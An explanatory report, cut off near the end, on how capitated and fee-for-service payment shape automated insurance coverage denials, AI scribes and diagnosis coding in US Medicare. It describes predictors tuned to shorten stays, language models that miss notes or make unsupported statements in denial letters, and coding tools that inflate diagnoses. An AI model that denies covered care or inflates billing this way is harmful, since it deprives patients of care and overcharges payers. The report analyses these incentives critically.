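# Automated Coverage Denials and AI Under Capitated or Risk-Bearing Payment

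## How care is paid for and who decides what is covered

An automated coverage denial is a decision by a health insurer, or a company working for one, to refuse or stop paying for care, where software made or influenced the decision. The software ranges from fixed rules that check billing codes to AI models that predict how long a patient will need care. CMS (2023), the federal agency that runs Medicare, wrote in a rule for private Medicare plans that checking whether care should be covered holds down costs and spares patients care they do not need. But many of the organisations that do these checks also keep the money they do not spend on care.

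Most of the evidence on the subject comes from the United States, and much of it from Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Original Medicare, the branch run by the government, pays providers for each covered service. In the other branch, Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private plans a fixed amount per member, adjusted for health, to provide Medicare benefits. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 million people are in Medicare Advantage, 55% of those eligible, up from 19% in 2007. Two companies, UnitedHealth Group and Humana, cover 46% of them, so one company's choice of review software can affect seven to nine million people.

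### Four payment arrangements

Fee-for-service pays providers for each service they deliver, so more services bring more revenue. For a nursing facility, the unit of service is a day. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, lists six components of the daily rate, from nursing to room and board, in *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025). For an urban facility in fiscal year 2026, they add up to about $524, before adjustments for local wages, the patient's condition and the day of the stay. Twenty days at that rate come to roughly $10,500. The rate is generous on the whole. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2026) put freestanding facilities' margin on Original Medicare patients at 24% in 2024. An extra day usually earns the facility money, whether or not the patient needs it.

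Capitation is a fixed payment per person per period, from which the recipient must pay for that person's care. Medicare Advantage plans receive this payment monthly. According to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024), each plan bids the amount for which it would cover an average member, including overhead and profit. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark based on Original Medicare's spending in the same county. A plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus 50 to 70% of the difference, and it must spend the extra on added benefits or lower charges for members. Medicare also adjusts the base payment for the member's age, diagnoses and similar characteristics. The plan receives the same payment whether the member spends the month at home or in a nursing facility, and it must pay for every facility day out of that payment. Freed and colleagues cite a MedPAC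 estimate that Medicare spends 14% more per person on plan members in 2026 than on similar people in Original Medicare.

Shared savings falls between fee-for-service and capitation. An accountable care organization, a group of doctors and hospitals that is accountable for spending on a set of Original Medicare patients, still bills for each service. At the end of the year, Medicare compares total spending on those patients with a target. The group keeps part of any saving and, under some contracts, repays part of any excess. It cannot refuse coverage, so it can save only through what its clinicians recommend and how they organise care.

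A Medicare Advantage plan can also transfer its risk to a medical group or a specialised contractor. Under this arrangement, called delegated risk, the plan pays that company a fixed sum per member, or a share of the premium, and the company funds some or all of the care. The company often also decides which requests to approve, so a patient may never learn who denied her request. A risk-bearing entity is any insurer, medical group or contractor that gains when spending on care falls below a set amount and loses when spending exceeds it.

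### A nursing-facility stay in Original Medicare

Suppose an 82-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery and four days in hospital as an inpatient, she still can't get out of bed without help. Her doctor recommends a skilled nursing facility, which is usually part of a nursing home and has the staff to provide daily nursing and therapy. The care she would receive there is one form of post-acute care, which is care that follows a hospital stay.

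Coverage criteria are the written conditions under which an insurance contract or the law obliges the payer to pay for a service. Medicare's guidance page *Skilled nursing facility care* lists the criteria for that type of care. The patient must have been a hospital inpatient for at least three days in a row and must enter a Medicare-certified facility, generally within 30 days of leaving hospital. Her doctor or another provider must also find that she needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. Nights under "observation" do not count towards the three days, even if she spends them in the same hospital. Care qualifies whether it improves her condition, maintains it or slows its decline, so she does not lose cover merely because her recovery has levelled off.

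Most of these conditions can be checked against records. Whether a patient needs daily skilled care is a judgement about that patient, generally called a judgement of medical necessity. Two competent clinicians can disagree about it, so it matters a great deal who decides and what incentives they have.

Original Medicare does not require advance approval for a patient's stay in a skilled nursing facility. It requires approval for few other services, although a pilot now pays companies to review requests with AI and gives them a share of what Medicare would have spent on the services they deny. The hospital looks for a facility that will accept the patient, and the facility bills a Medicare contractor for the days she stays. At 2026 rates, once she has met a $1,736 deductible, she pays nothing for the first 20 days, $217 a day from day 21 to day 100, and the full cost after that.

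The facility usually starts the process of ending her coverage. Suppose it concludes in the third week that she no longer needs daily skilled care and that Medicare will not pay beyond Friday. By Wednesday it must give her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage with that date on it, and she has until noon on Thursday to ask for a fast appeal. According to Medicare's page *Fast appeals*, a Quality Improvement Organization, which is an independent reviewer working for Medicare, then takes the case. The facility must give its detailed reasons by the end of the day the reviewer contacts it, and the reviewer decides by close of business on the day after it has the information it needs. If she loses, she may have to pay for any day she stays after Friday, a risk that can lead people to go home before they have an answer.

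Medicare's contractor can still refuse to pay the bill after the patient has gone home, and appealing is then much slower. CMS's *Original Medicare (Parts A and B Fee-for-Service) Initial Determination/Appeals Process* lists five levels of appeal. The first goes back to the contractor, with 120 days to file and 60 days for an answer. The second goes to an independent contractor, the third to an administrative law judge if at least $200 is at stake, the fourth to the Medicare Appeals Council, and the fifth to a federal court if at least $1,960 is at stake.

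### The same stay in a Medicare Advantage plan

If she had joined a private plan, she would have faced up to three stages of utilization review, in which a payer checks whether a service is covered. Before care, the service needs prior authorization to go ahead as a covered benefit. During care, the plan decides whether to continue coverage, and afterwards it decides whether to pay the bill.

The federal regulations in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* require plans to apply Original Medicare's coverage criteria, including those for nursing-facility care. A plan must consider the member's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. It may waive the three-day hospital stay that Original Medicare requires before nursing-facility care. It may add internal criteria only where Medicare's are "not fully established", and it must publish them with the supporting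 evidence.

That exception can apply broadly, because Medicare's criteria count as not fully established when a plan needs additional criteria to interpret general provisions consistently, and "daily skilled care" is a fairly general provision. The plan must show that the clinical benefits of its extra criteria are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed or reduced access. The insurer Arkansas Health & Wellness repeats this test almost word for word in its policy, which puts federal rules and guidance first and allows other sources to fill the gaps.

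Our patient is still in the hospital while it asks the plan to approve the transfer. If her case is urgent, the plan has 72 hours to answer, according to CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart*. If the plan refuses, her first appeal goes back to the plan, which has another 72 hours. If it refuses again, it must automatically forward the case to an independent reviewer, according to Medicare's page *Appeals in Medicare health plans*. The reviewer also has 72 hours. She can therefore wait nine days for the first outside decision even if everyone meets the deadlines, and longer with extensions. Later appeals go to the judge, the council and then the court, with the same dollar thresholds as in Original Medicare.

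Such delays may partly explain why plan members stay longer in hospital. AHCA/NCAL's *MedPAC June Report*, a summary by the nursing facilities' trade association, reports that their stays are 11.2% longer on average. It is unclear from this figure alone how much of the difference is due to waiting for approval and how much to differences between the patients.

If the plan instead approves the transfer, it will typically approve a limited number of days and then review the case again. When it decides that coverage should end, the facility gives her the same Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, with the same two days' warning, but now the plan or its contractor has made the decision, and her therapists may disagree with it. According to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*, an appeal requested on time bypasses the plan and goes straight to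 the independent reviewer. The Federal Register (2003) traces this route to a lawsuit settlement in which the agency agreed to propose independent fast-track review for plan members.

A patient who wins an appeal may have to appeal again. *New Year, New NOMNC and DENC Forms*, from LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, reports that some patients had to appeal as many as nine times because a new notice followed within a day or two of each success. These accounts are anecdotes from members and do not show how common the practice was. Revised forms now require a plan that issues another notice to identify what has changed in the patient's condition since the successful appeal. Since January 2025, plan members who miss the deadline can still appeal to the independent reviewer, and those who have already left the facility keep their right to appeal.

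### Four outcomes

At the end of all this the patient may have gone without care, or without payment for it, in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What happens | What record remains | Where an appeal starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The plan declines to approve the stay before it begins | A denial notice | With the plan |
| Shortened stay | Cover ends while she is in the facility | An approved request, then a notice with an end date | With the independent reviewer |
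| Unpaid claim | She has had the care and the payer refuses the bill | A denied claim | With Medicare's contractor or the plan |
| Care not offered | She needed the stay, but nobody recommended or requested it | None | Nowhere, unless she asks the plan for a decision herself |

People who count denials often count either refused requests or early terminations of payment, but not both. A plan that approved every transfer and then stopped paying for every stay on the tenth day would have no refused requests. A denial of either kind is wrongful only if the service met the coverage criteria, and someone has to compare the patient's record with those criteria to find out.

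Care that is never offered is the hardest of the four to detect. In 2023, 18% of hospital discharges in Original Medicare went to a skilled nursing facility, compared with 15% in Medicare Advantage, according to AHCA/NCAL's *MedPAC Data Shows Lower SNF Use Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*. Refused requests may explain some of the gap. Some doctors may not have asked because they expected a refusal, and some patients may have gone home and done well. The two groups of patients may also have differed to begin with.

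### The software and what it is tuned to do

Four kinds of software appear along this patient's path. The oldest uses rules that match codes. It compares the diagnosis, service and dates on a request or claim with a table, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. In Original Medicare, such a rule could reject a nursing-facility claim without a prior three-day hospital stay. Anyone with access to the table can check whether the rule is right.

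A predictor is a statistical model that developers fit to the records of past patients. nH Predict, the tool at issue in a lawsuit over nursing-facility denials, is a predictor. Such a model might use the woman's age, diagnosis and mobility to estimate that she will stay 16 days, or to estimate the probability that she will need readmission. The 16-day estimate is based on patients who resemble her and does not establish that she will no longer meet the coverage criteria on day 17.

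Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process the medical record itself. A reviewer may use one to search several hundred pages of notes for evidence of daily skilled care, compare that evidence with the coverage criteria, or draft the denial letter. The model can miss a crucial therapy note or produce a statement that the record does not support.

Providers use decision support software for clinicians earlier in the process. It might suggest to a discharge planner that a patient could manage at home with visiting nurses. If the planner agrees, the provider sends no request to a payer, so if the suggestion is wrong, the patient is never offered the care they needed. Accountable care organizations and medical groups with delegated risk have a financial interest in what this software suggests, even if they never deny a claim.

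The stated purpose of any of these tools may differ from its effective objective, which is whatever people in practice select and adjust the deployed system to achieve. Suppose a plan buys a predictor to help staff prepare patients for discharge. Every few months, its managers compare two versions and keep the one that led to shorter stays, without checking how patients fared afterwards. The effective objective is then shorter stays, although no one wrote that down.

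A similar problem can occur in the training data. A proxy label is a recorded quantity, such as cost or length of stay, that developers use in training as a substitute for what they want to measure, such as need. Records show how many days past patients spent in a facility, but not how many they needed. A man who went home on day 20 because he could not afford $217 a day enters the data as someone who needed 20 days, and the model will predict a shorter stay for the next patient like him.

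## Working out what a payment contract rewards

Anyone who buys, audits or regulates a model can work out what its owner gains from each recommendation before examining the model. The calculation requires the payment contract, a price and a few rough estimates. It shows which mistakes would earn the owner money, and these are the mistakes the owner's staff have the least reason to look for. It does not show how the model behaves.

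### One request under three kinds of payment

The 82-year-old woman with the broken hip is in the nursing facility, and her therapists want her to stay ten more days. At about $524 a day, the stay would cost a little over $5,000, so let C = $5,000, ignoring any part she pays herself. Suppose the ten days are worth B = $20,000 to her if she needs them, because they prevent a fall or a return to hospital, and nothing if she doesn't. Let p be the probability that she needs them. The $20,000 is invented, and any dollar value for health is open to argument, but the results depend mostly on how B compares with C.

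If Original Medicare pays the facility by the day, the facility gains whenever the fee exceeds its cost. At the 24% margin that MedPAC reported, it would keep about $1,200 of the $5,000. That amount doesn't depend on the probability p, so the facility earns as much from a patient who almost certainly doesn't need the days as from one who almost certainly does.

Someone weighing benefit against cost would approve the days if the expected benefit, p × B, exceeds the cost, C, which means p must be above C/B = 5,000/20,000 = 0.25.

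A capitated payer saves C by refusing to cover the days. If the patient needed them, the payer later bears some share s of the benefit B she lost, by paying for her next hospital admission, losing her as a member or incurring a penalty. If p is the probability that she needs the days, the payer therefore gains from approving them only when p × s × B exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/(sB).

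| Share of the lost benefit that the payer bears (s) | Payer's later loss if it refuses a patient who needs the care (sB) | Payer gains from approving when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | $15,000 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | $5,000 | Never (it breaks even at p = 1) |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | Never |

At s = 0.1 the threshold is 2.5. No probability exceeds 1, so the payer gains from refusing even a patient who is certain to need the care. The same is true whenever s is below C/B.

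Now suppose 100 patients each have p = 0.4. Approving all of them would cost $500,000 and produce benefits worth $800,000. A payer with s = 0.5 saves the $500,000 by refusing them all and later bears $400,000, so it gains $100,000 while 40 people go without care they needed.

A more accurate model would help those 40 people if it could pick them out. The payer would then gain from approving their care, since each refusal would cost the payer $10,000 later. At s = 0.1, each refusal would cost the payer only $2,000, so it would gain from refusing their care however accurate the model was. Without some idea of s, a buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figures about whether a tool is safe to use.

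The payer's legal duty depends on the coverage criteria, not on any of these thresholds. If the ten days meet the criteria, the payer must cover them, whether they are worth $20,000 or $4,000 to the patient. Medicare's criteria are based on her need for daily skilled care, and a plan may not refuse because the days cost more than they are worth to her. The contract can also exclude care that is worth more to the patient than it costs. Original Medicare will not pay for a nursing-facility stay unless the patient has first spent three days in hospital, however much she would gain.

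When a reviewer is unsure whether a request meets the criteria, the remedy is more evidence about the patient, such as her latest therapy notes. If a specification contains a cut-off on p derived from cost, the buyer has replaced the contract's standard with an economic one.

### What a denial earns after appeals

Patients can appeal, which ought to make wrongful denials less profitable. Suppose a share a of denied patients appeal, and a share o of those appeals succeed. The payer then has to pay for a × o of the care it denied. If handling costs come to k per denial, averaged over all denials, its gain from each one is:

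C(1 − a × o) − k

With a = 0.1, o = 0.8 and k = $100, that is $5,000 × 0.92 − $100 = $4,500. These values of a and o are close to what Medicare Advantage plans have reported for prior authorization. Out of 1,000 denials, 100 patients appeal and 80 win, so the payer gives back only 8% of its averted spending even though most appeals succeed.

Raising the appeal rate would reduce the gain much more than raising the success rate. If every appeal succeeded, the gain would fall by only $100, to $4,400. If half of patients appealed instead of a tenth, and k stayed the same, it would fall to $2,900. In practice k would rise with the number of appeals. If the $100 in k comes entirely from handling appeals, each appeal costs the payer $1,000, and the gain would reach zero if everyone appealed. At the original appeal rate, a regulator would have to fine the payer $56,250 per overturned denial to remove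 the gain, because only 8 in 100 denials would be overturned.

The $4,500 leaves out several things, and they do not all point the same way:

- It ignores s. For a patient who is certain to need the care, the payer's later losses reduce the gain to $2,660 at s = 0.1. At s = 0.5 they turn it into a loss of $4,700.
- It assumes that a payer that loses an appeal pays the full C. If the patient went home while she was waiting, the payer has saved the cost of the days she missed, even though she won.
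- Some doctors stop requesting care that they expect the plan to refuse. The payer then saves C with no denial, no appeal and no handling cost.
- It leaves out lawsuits, regulators' penalties and damage to the payer's reputation.
- It gives the same answer for a correct denial as for a wrongful one, so a large gain is not evidence that the denial was wrong.

Appeals have even less effect on small sums. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically cutting many claims for complex office visits by one payment level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Suppose such a cut costs a clinic $50 and an appeal takes $60 of staff time. The clinic then has no financial reason to appeal, even if it is certain to win. The American Hospital Association (AHA), in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and coding, objects that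 some insurers make these cuts without reading the medical record and often reverse them on appeal. The AHA represents the hospitals that lose the money, but anyone with access to an insurer's claims could check both points.

### What raises or lowers the payer's share of the loss

No contract states s, and a payer may never have calculated it. An outsider can estimate it roughly by asking who pays for what happens to the patient next.

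Length of membership matters because some harm takes years to appear, and Medicare Advantage members can change plans every year. Suppose a denial leads to extra costs of $2,000 a year for five years, and 80% of members stay from one year to the next. The plan can expect to bear about $6,700 of the $10,000, and the rest falls on other plans or on Original Medicare. At the same rate, the plan can expect to bear about a tenth of a cost that arrives after ten years. The plan also stops spending on a patient when she dies, even though death is the worst outcome for her.

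Readmissions come sooner, and the plan usually pays for them. If a readmission costs the plan $15,000, the ten extra days pay for themselves only if they lower the chance of readmission by at least 33 percentage points, which is a large effect for ten days of therapy. The plan may also pay a contractor a fixed sum to cover post-acute care while still paying hospital bills itself. The contractor then saves the $5,000 by denying the extra days and bears none of the cost of a readmission, unless its contract makes it share that cost. An auditor should therefore estimate s for the company that makes the coverage decision, which may be the contractor rather than the plan.

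Medicare also rates its private plans from one to five stars and pays more to those with at least four. The ratings draw on measures such as readmissions and members' experience of their plan. A single denial hardly affects a rating that covers tens of thousands of people. A pattern of denials could be expensive for a plan just above the four-star cut-off but cost very little for a plan far from it.

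The minimum spending share limits how much of C the plan can keep. Medicare Advantage plans must spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement or repay the shortfall. A plan with $1 billion in revenue must therefore spend $850 million. If it is on course to spend $870 million, it can keep the first $20 million of averted spending but would have to give up anything beyond that, so further denials that year would gain it nothing. Because the floor is a percentage, a plan that raises its revenue can keep more dollars.

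Common ownership of plans and clinics complicates both sides of the comparison. UnitedHealth Group, for example, owns a large insurer and a large network of medical practices. When a plan pays a clinic with the same owner, the payment generally counts as spending on care, although the group may keep part of it as the clinic's profit. Ownership can also lower the real cost of approving care. If the group owned the nursing facility and earned the same 24% margin, the ten days would cost it $3,800 rather than $5,000, and its threshold at s = 0.5 would fall from 0.5 to 0.38. The group could therefore gain from approving a stay in its own facility and refusing the same stay in a competitor's. An auditor can look for this by comparing denial rates for similar patients at the group's facilities and at competitors'.

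### When a fixed payment rewards prevention

The same arithmetic can favour giving people more care. Suppose a predictor finds members who are likely to be hospitalised, a nurse's visit costs $200, and 20 visits prevent one admission. The capitated payer spends $4,000 to avoid a $15,000 admission. A hospital that bills for each admission would lose $15,000 in revenue and earn nothing from the visits unless someone paid for them separately.

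Kaiser Permanente, which combines a health plan with its own hospitals and medical groups, uses a tool called Advance Alert Monitor to estimate every hour whether a patient on an ordinary hospital ward is likely to deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Nurses at a remote centre check the alerts and contact the hospital's response team. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the tool's staggered introduction at 19 hospitals, comparing patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one where the tool was not yet running. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the tool.

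The study was not randomised, but the difference is large and the comparison fairly careful. It is weaker evidence about payment, because a hospital paid a fixed sum for each stay also saves money when a patient avoids intensive care. Kaiser's payment arrangement may therefore not be why the tool exists. The example does show that an organisation that keeps unspent money can use prediction to bring care to patients sooner.

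Fixed payment does not guarantee that such tools get built. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, considers capitation better suited to clinical AI than fee-for-service. But according to MedCity News' *How Should Clinical AI Be Paid For* (2026), PHTI also found that capitation lacks the incentives needed for adoption at scale. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) reports PHTI's explanation that fixed payments do not adequately reward the upfront cost of reorganising clinical work around the technology. Refusing a request needs no such investment, and the saving appears in the same year. A capitated organisation with a limited budget for AI may therefore prefer a review tool to a prevention tool, even if prevention would eventually save more.

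### Clinical tools when volume brings revenue

Payment per service tends to favour AI that adds billable work over AI that replaces it. HFMA (2026), the professional association for healthcare finance, gives the example of a doctor who bills by time. If a clinical tool helps cut the doctor's visits from 30 minutes to 15, the doctor is paid less per visit.

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models a provider that earns a fee for each reading of a scan. As AI improves, it first gains the provider's support and then loses it, because the provider's gain is the cost it saves through assistance minus the profit it loses on each reading the AI replaces. In the paper's numerical example, converted into dollars, assistance saves up to $25 a scan and each reading earns a $50 profit. While the AI only takes measurements, the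 provider can be up to $25 better off. Once the AI can replace the reading entirely, the provider still saves $25 but loses the $50 profit, so it is $25 worse off.

Under a fixed payment, each extra human reading loses money instead of making it, because it takes up a professional's time and brings in no fee. The provider therefore gains from too little review. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that has to pay clinicians to check a model's proposed denials.

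Fooken and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. Fooken and colleagues do not claim to know why any particular clinic bought the software.

The motive is documented in the case of Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software used by tens of thousands of doctors' offices. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the company admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion told the manufacturer it could expect a good return on its investment.

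When doctors opened a patient's record, an alert in a health-records tool showed them a question about pain and then a menu of treatments that included an opioid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), the alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019. Employees had estimated that it could bring the drugmaker almost 3,000 patients and up to $11.3 million in sales. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued guidelines that favoured non-opioid treatments and, where opioids were necessary, shorter-acting ones. The drugmaker and the health-records company both circulated the guidelines internally but left them out of the alert.

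The admission is much better evidence of the companies' purpose than of the alert's effect. Practice Fusion told its client that prescriptions were shifting towards the client's products, but it had a reason to report success, and neither account gives an independent estimate of how many prescriptions the alert caused. The government also alleged thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies, and Practice Fusion settled those claims without admitting liability. The company that paid for the alert earned more with every prescription, while the doctors who saw the alert had no stake in the payment. A buyer therefore has to ask who pays the software vendor as well as who pays the clinician. The settlement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it.

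### AI note-taking and billing codes

Current disputes over payment per service mostly concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and coding software, which searches notes for conditions that a provider can bill for. A fuller note can support a higher payment for the same visit. Scribes also relieve doctors of a lot of paperwork. Dai and colleagues report that vendors once sold scribes as a way to reduce that paperwork and now also advertise that they increase revenue.

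The most careful measurement comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 doctors from January 2023 to April 2025. They compared the change in billing after 698 of them started using an AI scribe with the change among the others over the same period. Scribe users billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units in which Medicare prices doctors' work) a week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of scribe users' claims.

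Scribe users also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so at least some of the gain came from extra visits. Doctors chose whether to use the tool, and those who did may have differed from those who did not in ways the study could not measure. Billing data also cannot show whether a higher bill for a visit reflects more care, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

A larger study, of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic medical centres, found a similar gain of at least $167 a month in extra income per doctor, or about $2,000 a year (mHealthSpot, *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*). The industry's own examples are several times larger. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a health system whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, and one vendor advertises $13,000 per clinician per year. A single system's increase may include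 growth that would have happened anyway, and vendors tend to publicise their best results.

Higher billing can also mean that doctors used to bill too little. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that six large health systems shifted towards higher-paying visit codes between 2018 and 2024, and attributed the shift mainly to better documentation. One of the firm's researchers said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors had probably been under-coding, perhaps partly for fear of prosecution for false claims. But the trend can't be wholly due to scribes, because generative AI scribes came into wide use only near the end of that period and the rules for coding visits changed during it.

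Insurers argue that the effect is larger and less innocent in hospitals, which generally receive a fixed sum per admission that is higher if the patient has recorded complications. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with 4.2 points in the others.

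They then looked at anemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the payment. Among hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The difference in growth is suspicious, but it does not show that the diagnoses were false, because many women with anemia never need a transfusion. The fast-growing hospitals also began at about half the rate of the others (4.0% against 7.9%), so some of the rise may be catching up. But catching up does not explain why they finished well above the others' 8.2%.

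An audit of patient records is better evidence. One Blue Cross plan reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system where complex coding had grown unusually fast, and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the anemia diagnosis. That is strong evidence of bad coding at that system, but the plan chose the system because it was an outlier, so the result can't be applied to hospitals in general. The plan also had a financial interest in the outcome.

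The connection with AI is weaker still. Wennberg and colleagues infer it from timing, because hospitals were adopting scribes and coding software over the same years. Digital Health Insights notes that the study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. BCBSA, the association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, nevertheless estimates that AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide. A further BCBSA analysis, released in September 2026, put the cost to its members' plans at $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The association's vice president for clinical affairs conceded that some of the increase might be correct coding, but she thought exaggeration was the more likely explanation (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans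 $942M more*).

Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. AHA reports that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, as simpler care moved out of hospitals. But hospitals calculate that measure largely from the codes on their bills, so it would also rise if they coded the same patients more aggressively. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers the overall effect of these tools on spending uncertain and their accuracy hard to verify.

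Taken together, the studies suggest that billing per doctor rises modestly after doctors start using scribes, but they do not establish how much of the increase is improper. A purchaser can see the incentive without knowing that share. A hospital that compares two coding tools by revenue will tend to keep the one that finds more billable conditions, whether or not anyone there wants to overcharge.

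Providers also use models to predict denials before they submit claims. Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026) trained one in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, using 539,266 lines from claims to a single US insurer, and tested it on 139,615 later lines. The insurer had denied 31.9% of all these lines. In the test, the model flagged about 76% of the denied lines, and about a third of the lines it flagged had been accepted. Such a tool can help a clinic add a missing code before it sends the bill. But the model learned which claims this insurer denies, whether or not the insurer was entitled to deny them. If the insurer wrongly denies a type of care, the model will flag claims for that care, and the clinic may stop billing for it or stop offering it.

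### AI that searches for diagnoses under capitation

A capitated plan gains from recording more illness but not from billing for more visits. Under risk adjustment, Medicare multiplies the plan's base payment for each member by a risk score that goes up with certain recorded diagnoses. Suppose the base payment is $1,000 a month and a member's score is 1.0. If a newly recorded diagnosis adds 0.15 to the score, the plan receives another $150 a month, or $1,800 a year, whether or not anyone treats the condition.

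Without the adjustment, plans would lose money on sick members and profit from avoiding them. But a diagnosis generally has to be documented again each year to count, and busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions. A plan can therefore earn more by searching records for the omitted conditions, and AI makes that search much cheaper.

Risk adjustment also lowers s. If the woman with the broken hip goes home too early and develops a lasting complication, the plan may have to pay for more care. But it can also record the complication and receive a higher payment for her the next year, which offsets part of the cost of the denial.

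Dai and colleagues compare how scribes affect revenue under fee-for-service and Medicare Advantage. A fuller note can support a higher fee-for-service bill, and the money goes to the clinician or health system. In Medicare Advantage, the note can raise the member's risk score, and the money goes first to the plan. The doctor benefits only if she receives some of it under her contract, for example because her group gets a share of the plan's premium.

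Research from before the current AI tools, cited by Dai and colleagues, shows that plans' reviews of old records and visits to members' homes raise risk scores and payments. Hospitals have also long used automatic reminders in their records software to prompt doctors for diagnoses that count towards the score. The effect of AI itself is less well documented. Riverside Health in Virginia reported 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit with an AI scribe, in figures that the scribe's vendor published. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Neither figure shows how many of the added diagnoses were correct, or whether patients were treated for them.

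*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of what clinicians write about AI scribes, found that many clinicians valued the tools for capturing the wording that billing and risk adjustment require. Several doubted that the tools let them see more patients.

AHA cites a MedPAC finding that exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025. It also notes that in 2026 one insurer settled a federal lawsuit over its diagnosis coding and Massachusetts sued another. A settlement is not a finding of guilt, the Massachusetts claims are allegations, and AHA does not attribute any of this to AI. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a plan that gains from each added diagnosis will be attracted to software that adds diagnoses.

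Medicare already reduces payments to all plans to offset heavier coding, and Dai and colleagues expect larger reductions if AI speeds it up. A plan that records only the diagnoses its doctors happen to write down takes the same reduction as its competitors without having received the extra revenue. It may buy a diagnosis-search tool to avoid falling behind, so the purchase alone is not evidence that it intends to overcharge.

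A plan may use two models on the same patient and gain money when one rates her as sicker and the other rates her as ready to go home. The AHA accuses insurers of a similar inconsistency in their figures, presenting members as sicker when they seek payment and healthier when bills arrive. An auditor can test a plan for this by comparing the diagnoses it submits with its coverage reviews. If the plan told Medicare in March that the woman with the broken hip has heart failure, her nursing-facility review in April should account for it. If it doesn't, either the diagnosis was unsupported or the reviewer ignored a relevant condition, and her medical record should show which.

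## What capitation did to care before algorithms

U.S. insurers and medical groups worked under fixed payments long before they had predictive models. Researchers have measured how much less care patients received under these payments and, less completely, how those patients fared.

A health maintenance organization (HMO) takes a fixed premium and provides or arranges nearly all of a member's care, usually through its own doctors or a limited network. A few HMOs had existed for decades when Congress passed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in 1973. The Act offered grants and loans to new HMOs and required many employers to offer their workers an HMO where one was available. By 1988 more than 30 million Americans belonged to prepaid group practices, three times as many as in 1981, according to *Physician Motivation and the Structure of Incentives in Prepaid Group Practice* (Tinkler,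 1989). HMOs had about 60 million members by 1996. Medicare followed more slowly, with 6% of elderly beneficiaries in HMOs in 1990 and nearly 20% in 2000, according to *Fee-for-service Medicare plans offer better quality care than Medicare HMO plans*, a summary of federally funded research.

In the 1990s, patients and doctors protested refused referrals and hospitals that sent mothers home within a day of giving birth. In 1996 Congress required insurers that cover childbirth to pay for at least 48 hours in hospital after a normal delivery. Many states gave patients a right to independent review of denials, and employers moved workers into plans with wider networks and fewer approval requirements. Congress debated a general patients' bill of rights for several years without enacting one. Private Medicare plans lost members for a while, then grew again after Congress raised their payments in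 2003.

### The RAND experiment

People who choose an HMO tend to differ from people who don't, so simple comparisons between the two groups are unreliable. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment avoided this problem by assigning families to insurance plans at random. According to RAND's *The Health Insurance Experiment*, the study ran from 1971 to 1982 and included more than 7,700 people, all under 65. In Seattle, some participants joined the Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound, a nonprofit HMO.

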